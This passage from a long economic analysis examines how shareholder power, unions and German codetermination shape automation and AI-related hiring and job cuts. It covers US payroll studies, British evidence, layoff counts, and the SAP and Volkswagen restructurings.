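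Unions weakened the effect of large shareholders. A 10-percentage-point rise in the largest institution's stake went with 4.1% fewer jobs in industries without union coverage, but 0.7% fewer where unions covered about 18% of workers. The same owner could have quite different effects on jobs in two American industries, even under the same company law.

### Less hiring, again

A follow-up, *The Labor Market Impact of Shareholder Power* (Falato, Gallego and colleagues, 2024), tracked individual workers in 23 American states. In the six years after large institutional stakes grew, employees lost an average of 10% of one year's pay, compared with employees of firms whose new institutional owners were more dispersed. The best-paid third lost 16%, while the lowest-paid third lost little or nothing. The top five earners at each firm, probably its executives, lost 43%.

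The economists think this pattern arose because highly paid staff had been receiving the largest share of the firm's profits and so had the most to lose when shareholders became more powerful. Routine-task automation is an unlikely explanation, because robots and office software have usually threatened other workers more than executives.

The firms reduced employment by hiring fewer people, with no clear change in the number who left. Over six years, the estimated drop in hiring was about four times a normal year's recruitment. That is hard to reconcile with workplaces that were only about 2% smaller, so the direction of the estimate is more believable than its size.

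Hiring also fell in German plants with works councils and in highly unionised American cities, probably because existing workers were protected, whereas here the pressure came from shareholders. Strong workers and strong owners can both lead managers to stop hiring before they start dismissing people, so a fall in entry-level recruitment does not show which kind of governance a firm has.

### When competing employers have the same owners

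None of these ownership results shows that firms bought machines. *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by studying patents. It examines common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in several firms.

Their theory starts from the fact that a large employer raises local wages when it hires. Its competitors then have to pay their own staff more. A firm would normally ignore this cost to its competitors, but investors who own shares in both firms would not want it to. If managers act in those investors' interests, the cost of hiring becomes:

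cost of one more worker = wage + rise in the firm's own wage bill + λ × rise in its competitors' wage bills

The weight a firm gives to its competitors' profits, λ (lambda), grows as the firms' owners overlap more. In an invented example, a firm and its competitor each employ 1,000 local people at a wage of 40,000 a year, and one more hire raises everyone's pay at both firms by 1 a year. The new worker costs the firm 41,000, including 1,000 in extra pay for its existing staff. If λ is 0.5, the firm also counts half of its competitor's extra 1,000, which brings the total to 41,500. The firm would now prefer a machine that does the job for 41,200, although neither the technology nor the wage has changed.

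To test the theory, the economists used 53 mergers between institutional investors from 1990 to 2010. When an investor that owns part of a firm merges with one that owns part of a local competitor, the two firms gain a common owner for reasons probably unrelated to either firm's automation plans. The sample covers 1,923 American public companies that held patents.

After such a merger, the average affected firm became 22.7 percentage points more likely to apply for an automation patent in a given year, compared with a base of 43%. A firm that had been filing three automation patents a year would file nearly five. Other patents did not clearly increase, nor did automation patents among firms that came to share an owner with companies that hire in different areas. The increase came from patents on production methods rather than on new automated products. These results fit the theory well.

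The employment result is less convincing. The estimates imply that the average firm went from growing by about 15% a year to shrinking by about 9%. A change that large is hard to believe when the typical case resembles a 5% shareholder merging with an investor that holds similar stakes in about eight local competitors. The estimated fall was also about as large for firms that did not compete for workers, though that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The decline in employment growth is therefore weak evidence that common owners were trying to hold down local wages.

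Emmens and colleagues also assume, rather than observe, that managers take account of their investors' other holdings. Falato and colleagues found that index-like investors, which own shares in many competing firms, were associated with higher employment. Both studies' findings can be true, because a fund can hold many companies without increasing the overlap between local competitors, but together they make it risky to blame common ownership for job losses in general.

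### Do these studies measure automation?

A firm may never use an invention it patents, or may sell it to others. Emmens and colleagues also relied on software that sorted patents by their wording and misclassified roughly one in five. It reasonably counted an automatic taco machine as automation, but it also counted a hair dye applicator. Even when a patent is correctly classified as automation, the invention need not replace anyone. One of their examples is a Ford system that tracks cars as they move through a factory.

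The other studies address the question less directly. The German study measures capital of all kinds, the study of business-trained managers measures mainly pay, and Falato and colleagues measure pay and headcount. Headcount could fall because machines took over the work, the remaining staff worked harder, or the firm produced less. Falato and colleagues find that after a 10-point rise in large institutional stakes, revenue per worker fell by about 4% within a year and then largely recovered, while shareholders' returns rose. If shareholders had pushed firms to install much better machines, revenue per worker should have risen, so either the firms did not automate much or they bought so-so technology.

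*Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology*, a summary of work in progress, looks directly at robots and AI. It compares American manufacturers partly or wholly owned by their employees with conventional firms of similar size in the same industry and area. Plants in employee-owned firms were considerably more likely to use robots and AI, especially where each worker's stake was larger. The summary suggests this is because worker-owners receive part of the gains and have some power to protect their jobs.

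The summary omits effect sizes and employment outcomes, and firms that choose employee ownership may differ from others in other ways. Still, the finding resembles the argument that Japanese workers accepted robots because they had secure jobs and bonuses tied to profits. It also fits the German finding that employee directors did not discourage investment. Workers' control over a firm may affect how workers fare after the firm buys a machine more than it affects whether the firm buys one.

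### Differences between firms and between countries

Only the study of business-trained managers measures the same change in two countries. Wages fell 6% in the United States and about 3% in Denmark, so the 3-point gap between the countries was half the size of the American fall.

This is a single comparison, and it concerns pay. No study measures differences in automation between firms and between countries on the same scale. German stock corporations with employee directors had at least 50% more capital per worker than those without, by the central estimates, whereas German carmakers used only about 20% more robots per blue-collar worker than American ones. But the first figure covers small companies and includes capital such as buildings and patents, so it isn't directly comparable with the robot figure for carmakers. Together they show only that large differences can exist under one national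 regime.

Large effects within firms can also produce small differences between countries. Suppose business-trained managers lower pay by 6% and run 50% of firms in one country and 30% in another (invented shares). If the firms are otherwise alike, average pay differs by only about 1.2%, because the shares differ by only 20 percentage points. A national regime can have a larger effect if it puts the same group in control of nearly every firm, as German law does by giving employees half the board seats in large companies. It can also change what those in control can do, as American unions apparently did by limiting the job losses that followed a rise in shareholder power.

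## The United States and Britain: AI in shareholder-led firms

If shareholder control leads firms to replace workers with AI, the effect should be easiest to see in the United States and Britain. American payroll records up to mid-2026 show no widespread job losses to AI, but they do show employment of young people lagging in the occupations most exposed to it, apparently because firms hire fewer of them. German manufacturers also hired fewer newcomers when they bought robots, so firms that are not shareholder-led can adjust in this way too.

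### Young workers in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work a large language model could help with or take over, whether or not an employer actually uses one.

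Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

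The economists attribute the gap to hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. Base pay hardly adjusted. The declines in employment were largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and did not appear where people mostly use it as an aid.

Differences in education are the biggest problem for this account. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points when the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. When they also controlled for interest rates and working from home, the estimate was 8 points and not clearly different from zero. Graduate jobs may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may mainly affect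 graduate jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and that they cannot yet say how much of it AI caused.

### A relative fall and an absolute one

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in two public sources. One is a set of government statistics on employment and hiring by industry and state. The other is the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. They treated the most exposed fifth of jobs as "exposed" and calculated:

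relative change = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

The first bracket removes anything that affects all young people, such as a poor year for school leavers. Subtracting the second removes anything that affects exposed jobs equally at every age, such as a slump in the software industry.

| Approximate % change in employment since 2022 | Industry statistics, to late 2025 | Household survey, July 2025 to September 2026 |
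|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed jobs | −14.3 | +0.2 |
| Young workers, other jobs | +8.2 | +7.9 |
| Older workers, exposed jobs | +2.3 | +8.6 |
| Older workers, other jobs | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| Relative change | −17.8 | −12.7 |

Both sources show a large relative fall, but only the industry statistics show an absolute one. In the household survey, about as many young people worked in exposed occupations in 2026 as in 2022, and the relative fall came from growth in the other three groups. A headline reporting a 13% decline would therefore wrongly suggest that one in eight young programmers or clerks had lost their jobs.

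The survey result is also fragile. There was no clear gap before mid-2025. When Meng and Chen give each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the estimate shrinks to about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The industry result holds up under the same check.

### Hiring or separations

Whether the gap comes from hiring or from separations (dismissals, quits and other departures) depends partly on how one counts them. Suppose a shop hires a 23-year-old in January who leaves in early March. A count of all hires and separations includes this person once as a hire and once as a separation. A count of only the hires still on the payroll at the end of the quarter leaves the person out. Employment at the end of March is the same either way.

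When Meng and Chen counted every hire and separation, separations accounted for about four-fifths of the net loss. When they left out jobs that began and ended within one quarter, hiring accounted for about three-fifths. Excluding these short jobs changes the result because young people hold many of them.

Young workers also depend more on hiring. In a hypothetical industry where new recruits make up 40% of young staff and 10% of older staff each year, cutting recruitment by a quarter at every age would reduce young employment by 10% and older employment by 2.5%. Meng and Chen found that hiring rates in exposed industries did not fall by a larger percentage for young people than for older workers. A general hiring slowdown in these industries could therefore explain part of the gap.

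The same industries had similar gaps, of about 17 and 19 points, after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both episodes, but this time their employment seems to have held steady or grown. That difference is more consistent with AI than with an ordinary downturn, but Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data.

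### Firms that adopted AI

Studies that identify which firms use AI give more direct evidence of firms' decisions. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) combined job adverts with the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Fewer than 4% of firms met this definition, but they accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

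Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell at adopters. After six quarters it was about 9% lower than at other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The gap remained when the two economists compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm, so causes that would affect both groups, such as falling sales, cannot explain it. In adverts for junior posts, adopters also dropped many of the tasks that AI can do.

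Firms that adopted AI hired far fewer juniors, while the juniors they already had became less likely to leave. This looks much like the pattern in the German factories that kept their welders and took on fewer apprentices. The change came within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. They add that the decline may be temporary if managers have overestimated AI. Huetsch found similar anticipation in heavily unionised American cities in the 1980s and attributed it to the cost of layoffs. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, firms act this way even where dismissal is fairly cheap.

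Adopters may have differed from other firms in ways that résumés do not show, and the study misses firms whose employees use AI without an official project. Not all the findings agree. Meng and Chen mention research in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, later hired more entry-level software engineers.

### Britain

The main British study, by the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink, compares firms and occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed, as he explained to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. It covers 75 million periods of employment and finds that the most exposed firms had cut total employment by 4.5% within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, according to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a research review by Fruits and Stout (2026), reports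 that the cuts fell mainly on junior posts and that firms advertised lower salaries for exposed occupations.

The British pattern therefore resembles the American one, with some sign that pay is affected too. But a job's exposure to AI doesn't show that firms have adopted it, and many exposed jobs are also desk jobs that people can do from home. If remote work makes beginners harder to train, firms would hire fewer of them with or without AI. In the American payroll data, allowing for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 18 to 15 points. This supports the American result but leaves open whether remote work explains the British one.

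### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

Figures on AI layoffs usually come from the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. According to the latest figures, reported in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 20,992 of the 75,321 job cuts they announced in November 2026. They cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

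This is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls. Announced cuts for all reasons also fell by 41% over the same period. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

The monthly numbers vary widely. According to CME Group (2026), employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. A few large companies can dominate any month, and Challenger counts a plan when the company announces it, even if it will take years to carry out, so the drop does not mean that AI became less capable.

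The count can overstate the role of AI because it records the reasons employers give. Executives whose pay depends on the share price have a motive to present job cuts as forward-looking instead of as a response to weak sales. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told the same trade publication that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Companies often cut jobs for several reasons at once, and some never carry out the cuts they announce.

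The layoff count can also understate AI's effect on jobs, probably by more than it overstates the effect, because it leaves out reduced hiring, unfilled vacancies and AI-related cuts that a company describes as "restructuring". If the payroll and résumé studies are right that firms adjust mainly through hiring, the count misses the main way AI affects employment.

### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

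Technology companies announced most of the AI-related cuts earlier in 2026. In November, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) announced that it would cut 20–30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, according to *Human Resources Director*. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer-products companies that month and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, compared with 1,380 in Ohio a year earlier. P&G's plan therefore probably accounts for much of November's AI total, although many of the cuts may not happen for years.

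A plan this slow need not involve many dismissals. A workforce has to lose about 5.4% of its members a year to shrink by 20% over four years, or about 8.5% a year to shrink by 30%. If enough people quit or retire, P&G could meet at least the lower target by leaving most of their jobs unfilled. X Motor in Japan also relied on retirements when it installed welding robots. A shareholder-led company can evidently choose gradual reduction too, at least when it anticipates the change.

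The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its job cuts. American insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including the worst month of the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers employ many people to process claims and documents, which language models do well, so AI is a more plausible reason for job cuts in insurance than in many other industries.

American law requires little of companies that dismiss workers. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it does not require severance pay. Blake (2026) found in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that notices filed under federal and state law covered just over 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month. The largest groups were at an ice-cream maker and the telecoms company Comcast. The true number is higher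 because smaller layoffs need no notice, but the gap between these notices and the 75,321 job cuts announced in a month shows that announcements only loosely track imminent dismissals.

British employers have more legal duties than American ones when they cut jobs. They must start consulting staff representatives at least 45 days before making 100 or more people redundant at one site, and they owe redundancy pay to anyone with two years' service. These duties protect existing staff but not people who have yet to be hired.

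### Rehiring

The consultancy Forrester reports that 55% of surveyed employers regret laying people off because of AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. Forrester forecasts that companies will quietly reverse half of these layoffs, but will hire abroad or at much lower pay. Neither figure shows how many people have got their jobs back.

If the forecast is right, low dismissal costs encourage this sort of mistake. Coatanlem and Coste estimate that a layoff costs more than four times as much in Germany as in the United States, measured in months of pay. An American manager who overestimates AI can dismiss people and hire again at modest expense, while a German manager has good reason to wait until the software has been shown to work. Some of the American layoffs could then be experiments that German firms would not have tried. This difference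 would come from employment protection, though, and not necessarily from shareholder influence.

### How much is due to shareholder control?

The most direct comparison suggests that the fall in junior employment is not limited to shareholder-led economies. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) uses résumé data to compare large firms in the United States and the European Union from 2021 to October 2025. Early-career employment fell in both, and fell more in jobs more exposed to AI. After controls for shocks to each firm, the declines were similar in size.

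Those controls may also hide an effect of governance. They remove anything that affected a whole firm, so if American owners had pushed companies to cut staff at every level, the comparison would not show it. The European Union also includes countries with very different dismissal costs, such as France and Denmark. European firms have been slower to adopt AI, so it is a little odd that the declines are so similar if AI caused both.

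Firms can have the same hiring pattern for different reasons. German manufacturers kept their existing workers partly because dismissing them was expensive and, in some plants, because a works council resisted. American firms may have kept their experienced staff because AI could not yet do their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks and manuals than knowledge they gain on the job, so it mainly replaces beginners. If so, firms in neither country have yet had to choose between keeping experienced workers and replacing them with AI. Once AI can do those workers' jobs, American and German firms would have more reason to behave differently, because only American firms can dismiss them cheaply.

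Differences within the United States also give little support to shareholder control as an explanation. Meng and Chen compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay union fees, and found almost identical falls in young people's relative employment. When they used union membership instead, the fall was about 6 points larger where membership was high. That fits Huetsch's finding that strong unions shift the burden of automation on to entrants. However, Meng and Chen chose this test after seeing their main results, and they do not claim that unions caused the difference.

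Neither comparison concerns ownership. Falato and colleagues found that firms hired less after large shareholders gained power, as firms adopting AI do now, but their workplace data end in 2015. A test for AI would compare adopters that have a few powerful shareholders with adopters whose ownership is dispersed, or listed companies with private ones. None of the payroll, survey and résumé studies does this, so they cannot show whether firms are responding to shareholder pressure or making a decision that any employer might make when software can do a beginner's work.

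## Germany: AI under codetermination

A German works council can delay an AI system that could monitor employees until the council gets acceptable terms, but it cannot reject a system simply because the system would replace people. If job cuts follow, the council can make the employer compensate those who leave, but it cannot forbid the cuts. At the software company SAP in 2024 and at Volkswagen in 2026, employee representatives had a clearer influence on how the companies would cut jobs than on how many they would cut.

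### Introducing an AI system

AI entered German labour law in 2021, when parliament amended the Works Constitution Act, as the law firm FGvW explains in *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights*. The amended Act mentions AI in three provisions but doesn't define it, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provisions cover the works council's right to an outside expert, its right to information about planned technology, and guidelines for selecting staff. Most of a council's influence over AI comes from older rules that apply to any technology.

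Covington's checklist *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) sets out employers' duties to works councils and when they arise. Suppose an insurer wants software that reads claims and drafts decisions. While still planning, the insurer must tell the works council what the software does, why the company wants it and how it will affect staff, and then discuss those effects with the council. It must also discuss its staffing plans and any ideas the council has for protecting jobs, such as retraining, but it does not have to accept the council's ideas.

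The council can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense to help it understand the software, but it must normally show that it needs one. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* explains that since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee.

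The insurer then needs the council's agreement if the software could monitor employees, for example by recording how many claims each clerk handles. The rule covers any system capable of monitoring, even if the insurer promises not to look at the records. The insurer also needs agreement on rules of conduct for using AI, and on any guidelines under which AI helps to choose whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, and a labour court can suspend the system in the meantime.

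The European Union's AI Act also requires employers to inform the works council before using a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many tools for screening applicants or assessing staff. A general assistant that summarises documents would not usually qualify as high-risk.

The council cannot reject the software for doing the clerks' work. But much office software records what its users do, so the council can often delay an AI project over monitoring and ask for a promise about jobs in return for its consent. An employer in a hurry may agree, but one willing to wait can refuse, because the conciliation committee only has to settle the monitoring dispute.

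### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In a case decided by the Hamburg labour court in January 2024, even the monitoring rule did not help the works council. A medical technology manufacturer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work and had published guidelines for their use. It did not install the software or provide accounts. Employees signed up themselves and used the tools through a web browser. The group works council, which represents staff across the company's subsidiaries, asked the court to order the company to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

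The court refused, holding that the guidelines told employees how to do their work, which an employer can decide alone, whereas the council's right of agreement covers rules about order and behaviour in the workplace. ChatGPT's provider might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. The browser could also record activity, but the employer and the council already had an agreement about browsers.

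This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, and it depended heavily on the employees' use of private accounts. If a company buys business accounts and its administrators can see who uses them, the monitoring rule probably applies. The ruling is therefore little help to employers with the AI systems most likely to replace people, because a company that automates claims handling is unlikely to run it through its clerks' personal accounts.

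### Cutting jobs because of AI

A second set of duties applies when a company with more than 20 employees plans a change that could seriously disadvantage much of its workforce. Such changes include large-scale redundancies, fundamental changes to the organisation and entirely new working methods, so an AI project can trigger these duties before anyone loses a job. The employer must inform the works council in good time and negotiate two agreements with it.

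The reconciliation of interests settles whether, when and how the change will happen. The works council can ask for fewer redundancies, a slower timetable or retraining instead of dismissal. According to Covington's checklist, it cannot force the employer to sign. But an employer who does not seriously try to reach agreement may owe compensation to the people it dismisses.

The other is the social plan, which compensates employees for what they lose, usually with severance pay and sometimes with help retraining. The council can enforce this one, because if talks fail, the conciliation committee writes the plan, weighing the employees' losses against what the company can afford.

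The employer must then consult the council about each dismissal. When choosing among people in comparable jobs, it must consider their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability under German dismissal law. A 26-year-old who joined last year will therefore usually be more likely to be dismissed than a 50-year-old colleague, even before the company decides whether to keep recruiting.

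The social plan has a gap that matters for AI, because under the Works Constitution Act a works council can't enforce one against a change consisting solely of redundancies unless there are enough of them. In a workplace with at least 500 employees, the redundancies must affect at least 10% of the staff and at least 60 people. Employees whom the company persuades to sign exit agreements count, but those who retire or resign of their own accord do not.

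If a claims office with 1,000 employees makes 100 of them redundant, the works council can enforce a social plan. If instead 50 people a year retire or resign and the office replaces none of them, it will have 200 fewer employees after four years and may owe nothing. The council could still argue that the software fundamentally changes how the office works, but there would be few displaced employees to compensate, and the people who would have filled those 200 posts have no claim.

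### How companies and councils use these rules

In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) examined AI in German personnel departments. They interviewed 14 people, including six company managers, and held three group discussions with works council advisers and representatives. They also surveyed 410 personnel managers in February 2025. AI agents were not yet common in offices then, so the survey probably understates how much these departments now automate.

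The managers said their employers had introduced AI mainly to work more efficiently, cut costs and streamline processes, and much less to develop staff. More than a fifth said their department used no AI tools, but 183 of the 410 managers (45%) reported informal use, whatever the company's policy. Works councils can hardly negotiate over tools that management has not officially introduced.

A consultant who advises councils told the researchers that councils often push for contract clauses that block unwanted uses of AI. The consultant also said that some international companies move sensitive personnel work to foreign affiliates or global service centres, where the German council has no authority, and that this is becoming more common. A software developer described a milder way to avoid negotiations. Its staffing software forecasts how many patients or shoppers will arrive but is designed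 to process no personal data, so most codetermination requirements do not apply. The law seems to have made this product less intrusive without reducing its ability to save labour.

The clearest case of replacement in the study comes from the German operations of an American software company. Its head of personnel said a chatbot and other tools had taken over work that clerks used to do with lists and spreadsheets, and that those jobs had "disappeared". Kalff and Simbeck write that the clerks were laid off. But the head of personnel also said the idea was for people to do completely different tasks, so at least some of them may have moved to other posts. The study does not report what a works council did about it.

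So few interviews are hard to generalise from, and the trade unions' Hans Böckler Foundation paid for the research. Still, the accounts of companies avoiding codetermination do not make the system the unions support look good. Ernesto Klengel, director of the foundation's labour law institute, similarly concedes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that, although councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, standards above company level are essential.

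A wider review gives some support to the idea that employee representation matters once a company has decided to automate. *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* (Krzywdzinski, 2026) covers 77 studies from several countries, based on interviews, observation and archives. Automation made some jobs more skilled and others less so, and management's strategy, the power of labour and established working habits helped explain the difference. The review deliberately left out effects on employment, so it concerns the quality of the jobs that remain.

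### SAP's restructuring of 2024

SAP, Germany's largest software company, has already carried out a large restructuring that it linked to AI. The plan, announced in January 2024, was to affect about 8,000 positions and increase the company's focus on AI for businesses. finanzen.at's *SAP's restructuring plan to affect about 8,000 employees* reports that SAP expected to spend about €2 billion, to rely mainly on voluntary departures and retraining, and to end the year with about as many staff as before.

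In Germany, SAP offered severance and early retirement and ruled out compulsory redundancies. It agreed with the works council on criteria for who could leave, and it could turn down employees whose knowledge was essential. About twice as many employees applied as the company had planned for, according to heise online's *Severance pay, retirement*.

The programme removed about 10,000 positions worldwide and cost about €3 billion, or €300,000 per position. That is close to the €280,000 per layoff that Coatanlem and Coste calculated for Infineon, although SAP retrained some of the people affected. Employee representation apparently helped to make the departures voluntary and expensive. It did not make the programme smaller, since SAP removed a quarter more positions than it had originally planned.

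SAP also hired for new roles, so the restructuring changed the mix of skills in its workforce but left the total size roughly the same. Its managers then switched to smaller, continuous cuts. In 2025 they planned to remove 1–2% of posts worldwide, or up to about 2,200, according to heise online's *Like brushing your teeth*.

### The cuts SAP is considering now

On 26 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs, or 9% of its workforce of more than 110,000, as it rebuilt its business around AI. Dina (2026) adds in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom* that SAP had asked every department to find savings, and that product development, engineering and sales were the main targets. The final number could change in talks with employee representatives.

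SAP has not confirmed the plan. It told the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* that AI was changing roles but that it had not decided on further measures (Cornelißen, 2026, *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen*). On 30 November, Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026) still described the cuts as under consideration. Insiders expect an announcement in late January 2027, when SAP publishes its annual results.

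Reports differ on how well SAP's German employees are protected. Bloomberg wrote that the works council had negotiated a job guarantee until 2028. The technology news site heise said this was wrong and that the existing job security agreement expires at the end of 2026. The local branch of the metalworkers' union IG Metall had already complained in October that the new framework agreement does not expressly rule out compulsory redundancies and mainly sets severance amounts.

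If heise and the union are right, SAP would announce the cuts a few weeks after the stronger protection expires. The new agreement would then resemble a social plan negotiated in advance, under which employees know their compensation but have no right to keep their jobs. SAP could still rely on voluntary departures, as it did in 2024.

*WirtschaftsWoche*'s insider also said that fewer people will have to go in the United States if more volunteer to leave in Germany. This suggests that SAP has a worldwide target and will make up any shortfall where dismissal is easier. German rules could then shift some of the job losses from German employees to American ones without reducing the total. None of the reports gives the number of jobs at risk in either country.

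It is also unclear how many of these jobs AI would take over. AI tools can now do much of the work of developing software, and SAP's chief executive wants to change how the company does it, so direct replacement is plausible. But SAP also needs money. The Next Web's *SAP freezes hiring and travel to shovel cash into AI* reports that the company froze both in July to pay for AI, and that its shares had by then fallen about 33% in 2026 because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for its traditional software. A company can cut jobs to fund AI, or because AI helps its competitors, even if it has no software to do the work of the people who leave.

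SAP's hiring freeze is so far more definite evidence than its reported redundancy plan. The company stopped nearly all recruitment months before the plan. Shareholder-led firms in the United States likewise cut junior hiring before dismissing experienced staff. Employee representatives hold half the seats on SAP's supervisory board, but they do not seem to have shielded the company from pressure to show investors an AI strategy.

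### Volkswagen's agreement

Volkswagen's employees have more power than those of almost any other German company. They hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and a 1960 law requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or relocating a plant. Many interpret this as giving labour a veto over plant closures. The state of Lower Saxony, which owns part of the company and has six of its plants, often shares the employees' interest in keeping them open.

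In September 2026, Volkswagen's management and unions nevertheless agreed to cut about 100,000 jobs by the end of the decade. Japan Today's *Volkswagen says it will cut 100,000 jobs by end of decade* reports that about 50,000 of these cuts were new and that the two sides had already agreed on the rest. The total is about 15% of the company's worldwide workforce. The supervisory board approved the plan unanimously, so the employee directors voted for it.

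Reports attributed the cuts to American tariffs, uneven demand for electric cars, and strong competition in China and from Chinese manufacturers, not to AI. Some of the cuts may eventually involve AI, but the agreement is not evidence that Volkswagen is replacing workers with it. The agreement does show how codetermination works when a company is determined to shrink.

The two sides agreed that they could not guarantee the long-term future of four German plants, including the highly automated electric-car plant at Zwickau. The union and employee representatives stressed that they had not approved any closures, and the company is looking for other uses for the plants. The employee side therefore accepted very large job cuts but kept some influence over closures, which would do the most damage to a region.

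The additional 50,000 job cuts come to roughly 12,000 a year until 2030, or just under 2% of the group's workforce annually. Retirements and resignations could cover much of that, though closing a plant would concentrate the cuts in one place. In an earlier agreement, from December 2024, Volkswagen ruled out compulsory redundancies at its main German company until the end of 2030. But the same agreement cut apprenticeships for school leavers by more than half, from 1,400 to 600 a year.

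Employee representatives may also have given up some future power. Volkswagen said its supervisory board had asked for a new decision-making structure, with approval thresholds closer to those at other companies. Depending on the details, this could weaken labour's influence over plants. Even Volkswagen's unusually strong codetermination is now open to negotiation, as one would expect from Hall and Thelen's account of institutions.

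The SAP and Volkswagen cases cannot show how many jobs either company would have cut without employee representatives. Managers who know they need the board's approval may propose fewer cuts from the start, or include extra cuts so that they have something to concede.

### Labour shortage

Many German employers present AI as a way to cope with a labor shortage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany’s AI rollout is being sold as a fix for its worker shortage*, reports that the country is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers a year. A homebuilder in the northwest introduced AI in its back office and reduced invoice processing time from four working days to two, without cutting jobs.

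This may be what it looks like, but a firm that no longer needs to fill a vacancy has still replaced labour. Whether anyone loses depends on whether a suitable applicant was available. The homebuilder's example doesn't show whether one was, and it is too small to support much of a conclusion about the economy.

A shortage of workers can also discourage firms from using AI. Kalff and Simbeck found that some employers were reluctant to let software screen applicants because it might reject good candidates in fields where they are scarce. These tools save the most time when a job attracts many applications, and rejected applicants also face the most competition for those jobs.

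Findeisen and colleagues found that, for robots, works councils matter only where workers are easy to replace. If the same is true of AI, they will make little difference to the homebuilder's bookkeepers while the shortage lasts, and more difference to programmers if AI leaves many of them looking for work. SAP's reported focus on developers could therefore be a better test than the many firms that use AI to cope with vacancies.

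### AI and German employment

Companies in Germany have so far blamed AI for job cuts less often than American companies have, according to Cornelißen, who relies on figures from the digital industry association Bitkom. The difference could come from dismissal costs, slower adoption or labour shortages. German chief executives may also avoid naming AI as the reason for cuts because doing so could start an argument with the works council.

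In a 2025 survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, about 27% of the German companies surveyed said AI would lead to job losses within five years. These expectations are weak evidence, especially because AI has improved so much since the survey.

Evidence on young Germans is thinner than the American evidence from payroll data. The European figures from Bagnoli and colleagues combine Germany with other countries. Germany's economy also shrank in 2023 and 2024, as companies began to use generative AI, so a fall in junior hiring would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

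A study of AI like the one Findeisen and colleagues did of robots would help. It would follow workers at companies that adopted AI, with and without works councils. It would count the entry-level workers those companies hired as well as the staff they kept, because plants with councils hired fewer people when they installed robots.

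## Japan: AI, hiring cuts and voluntary retirement

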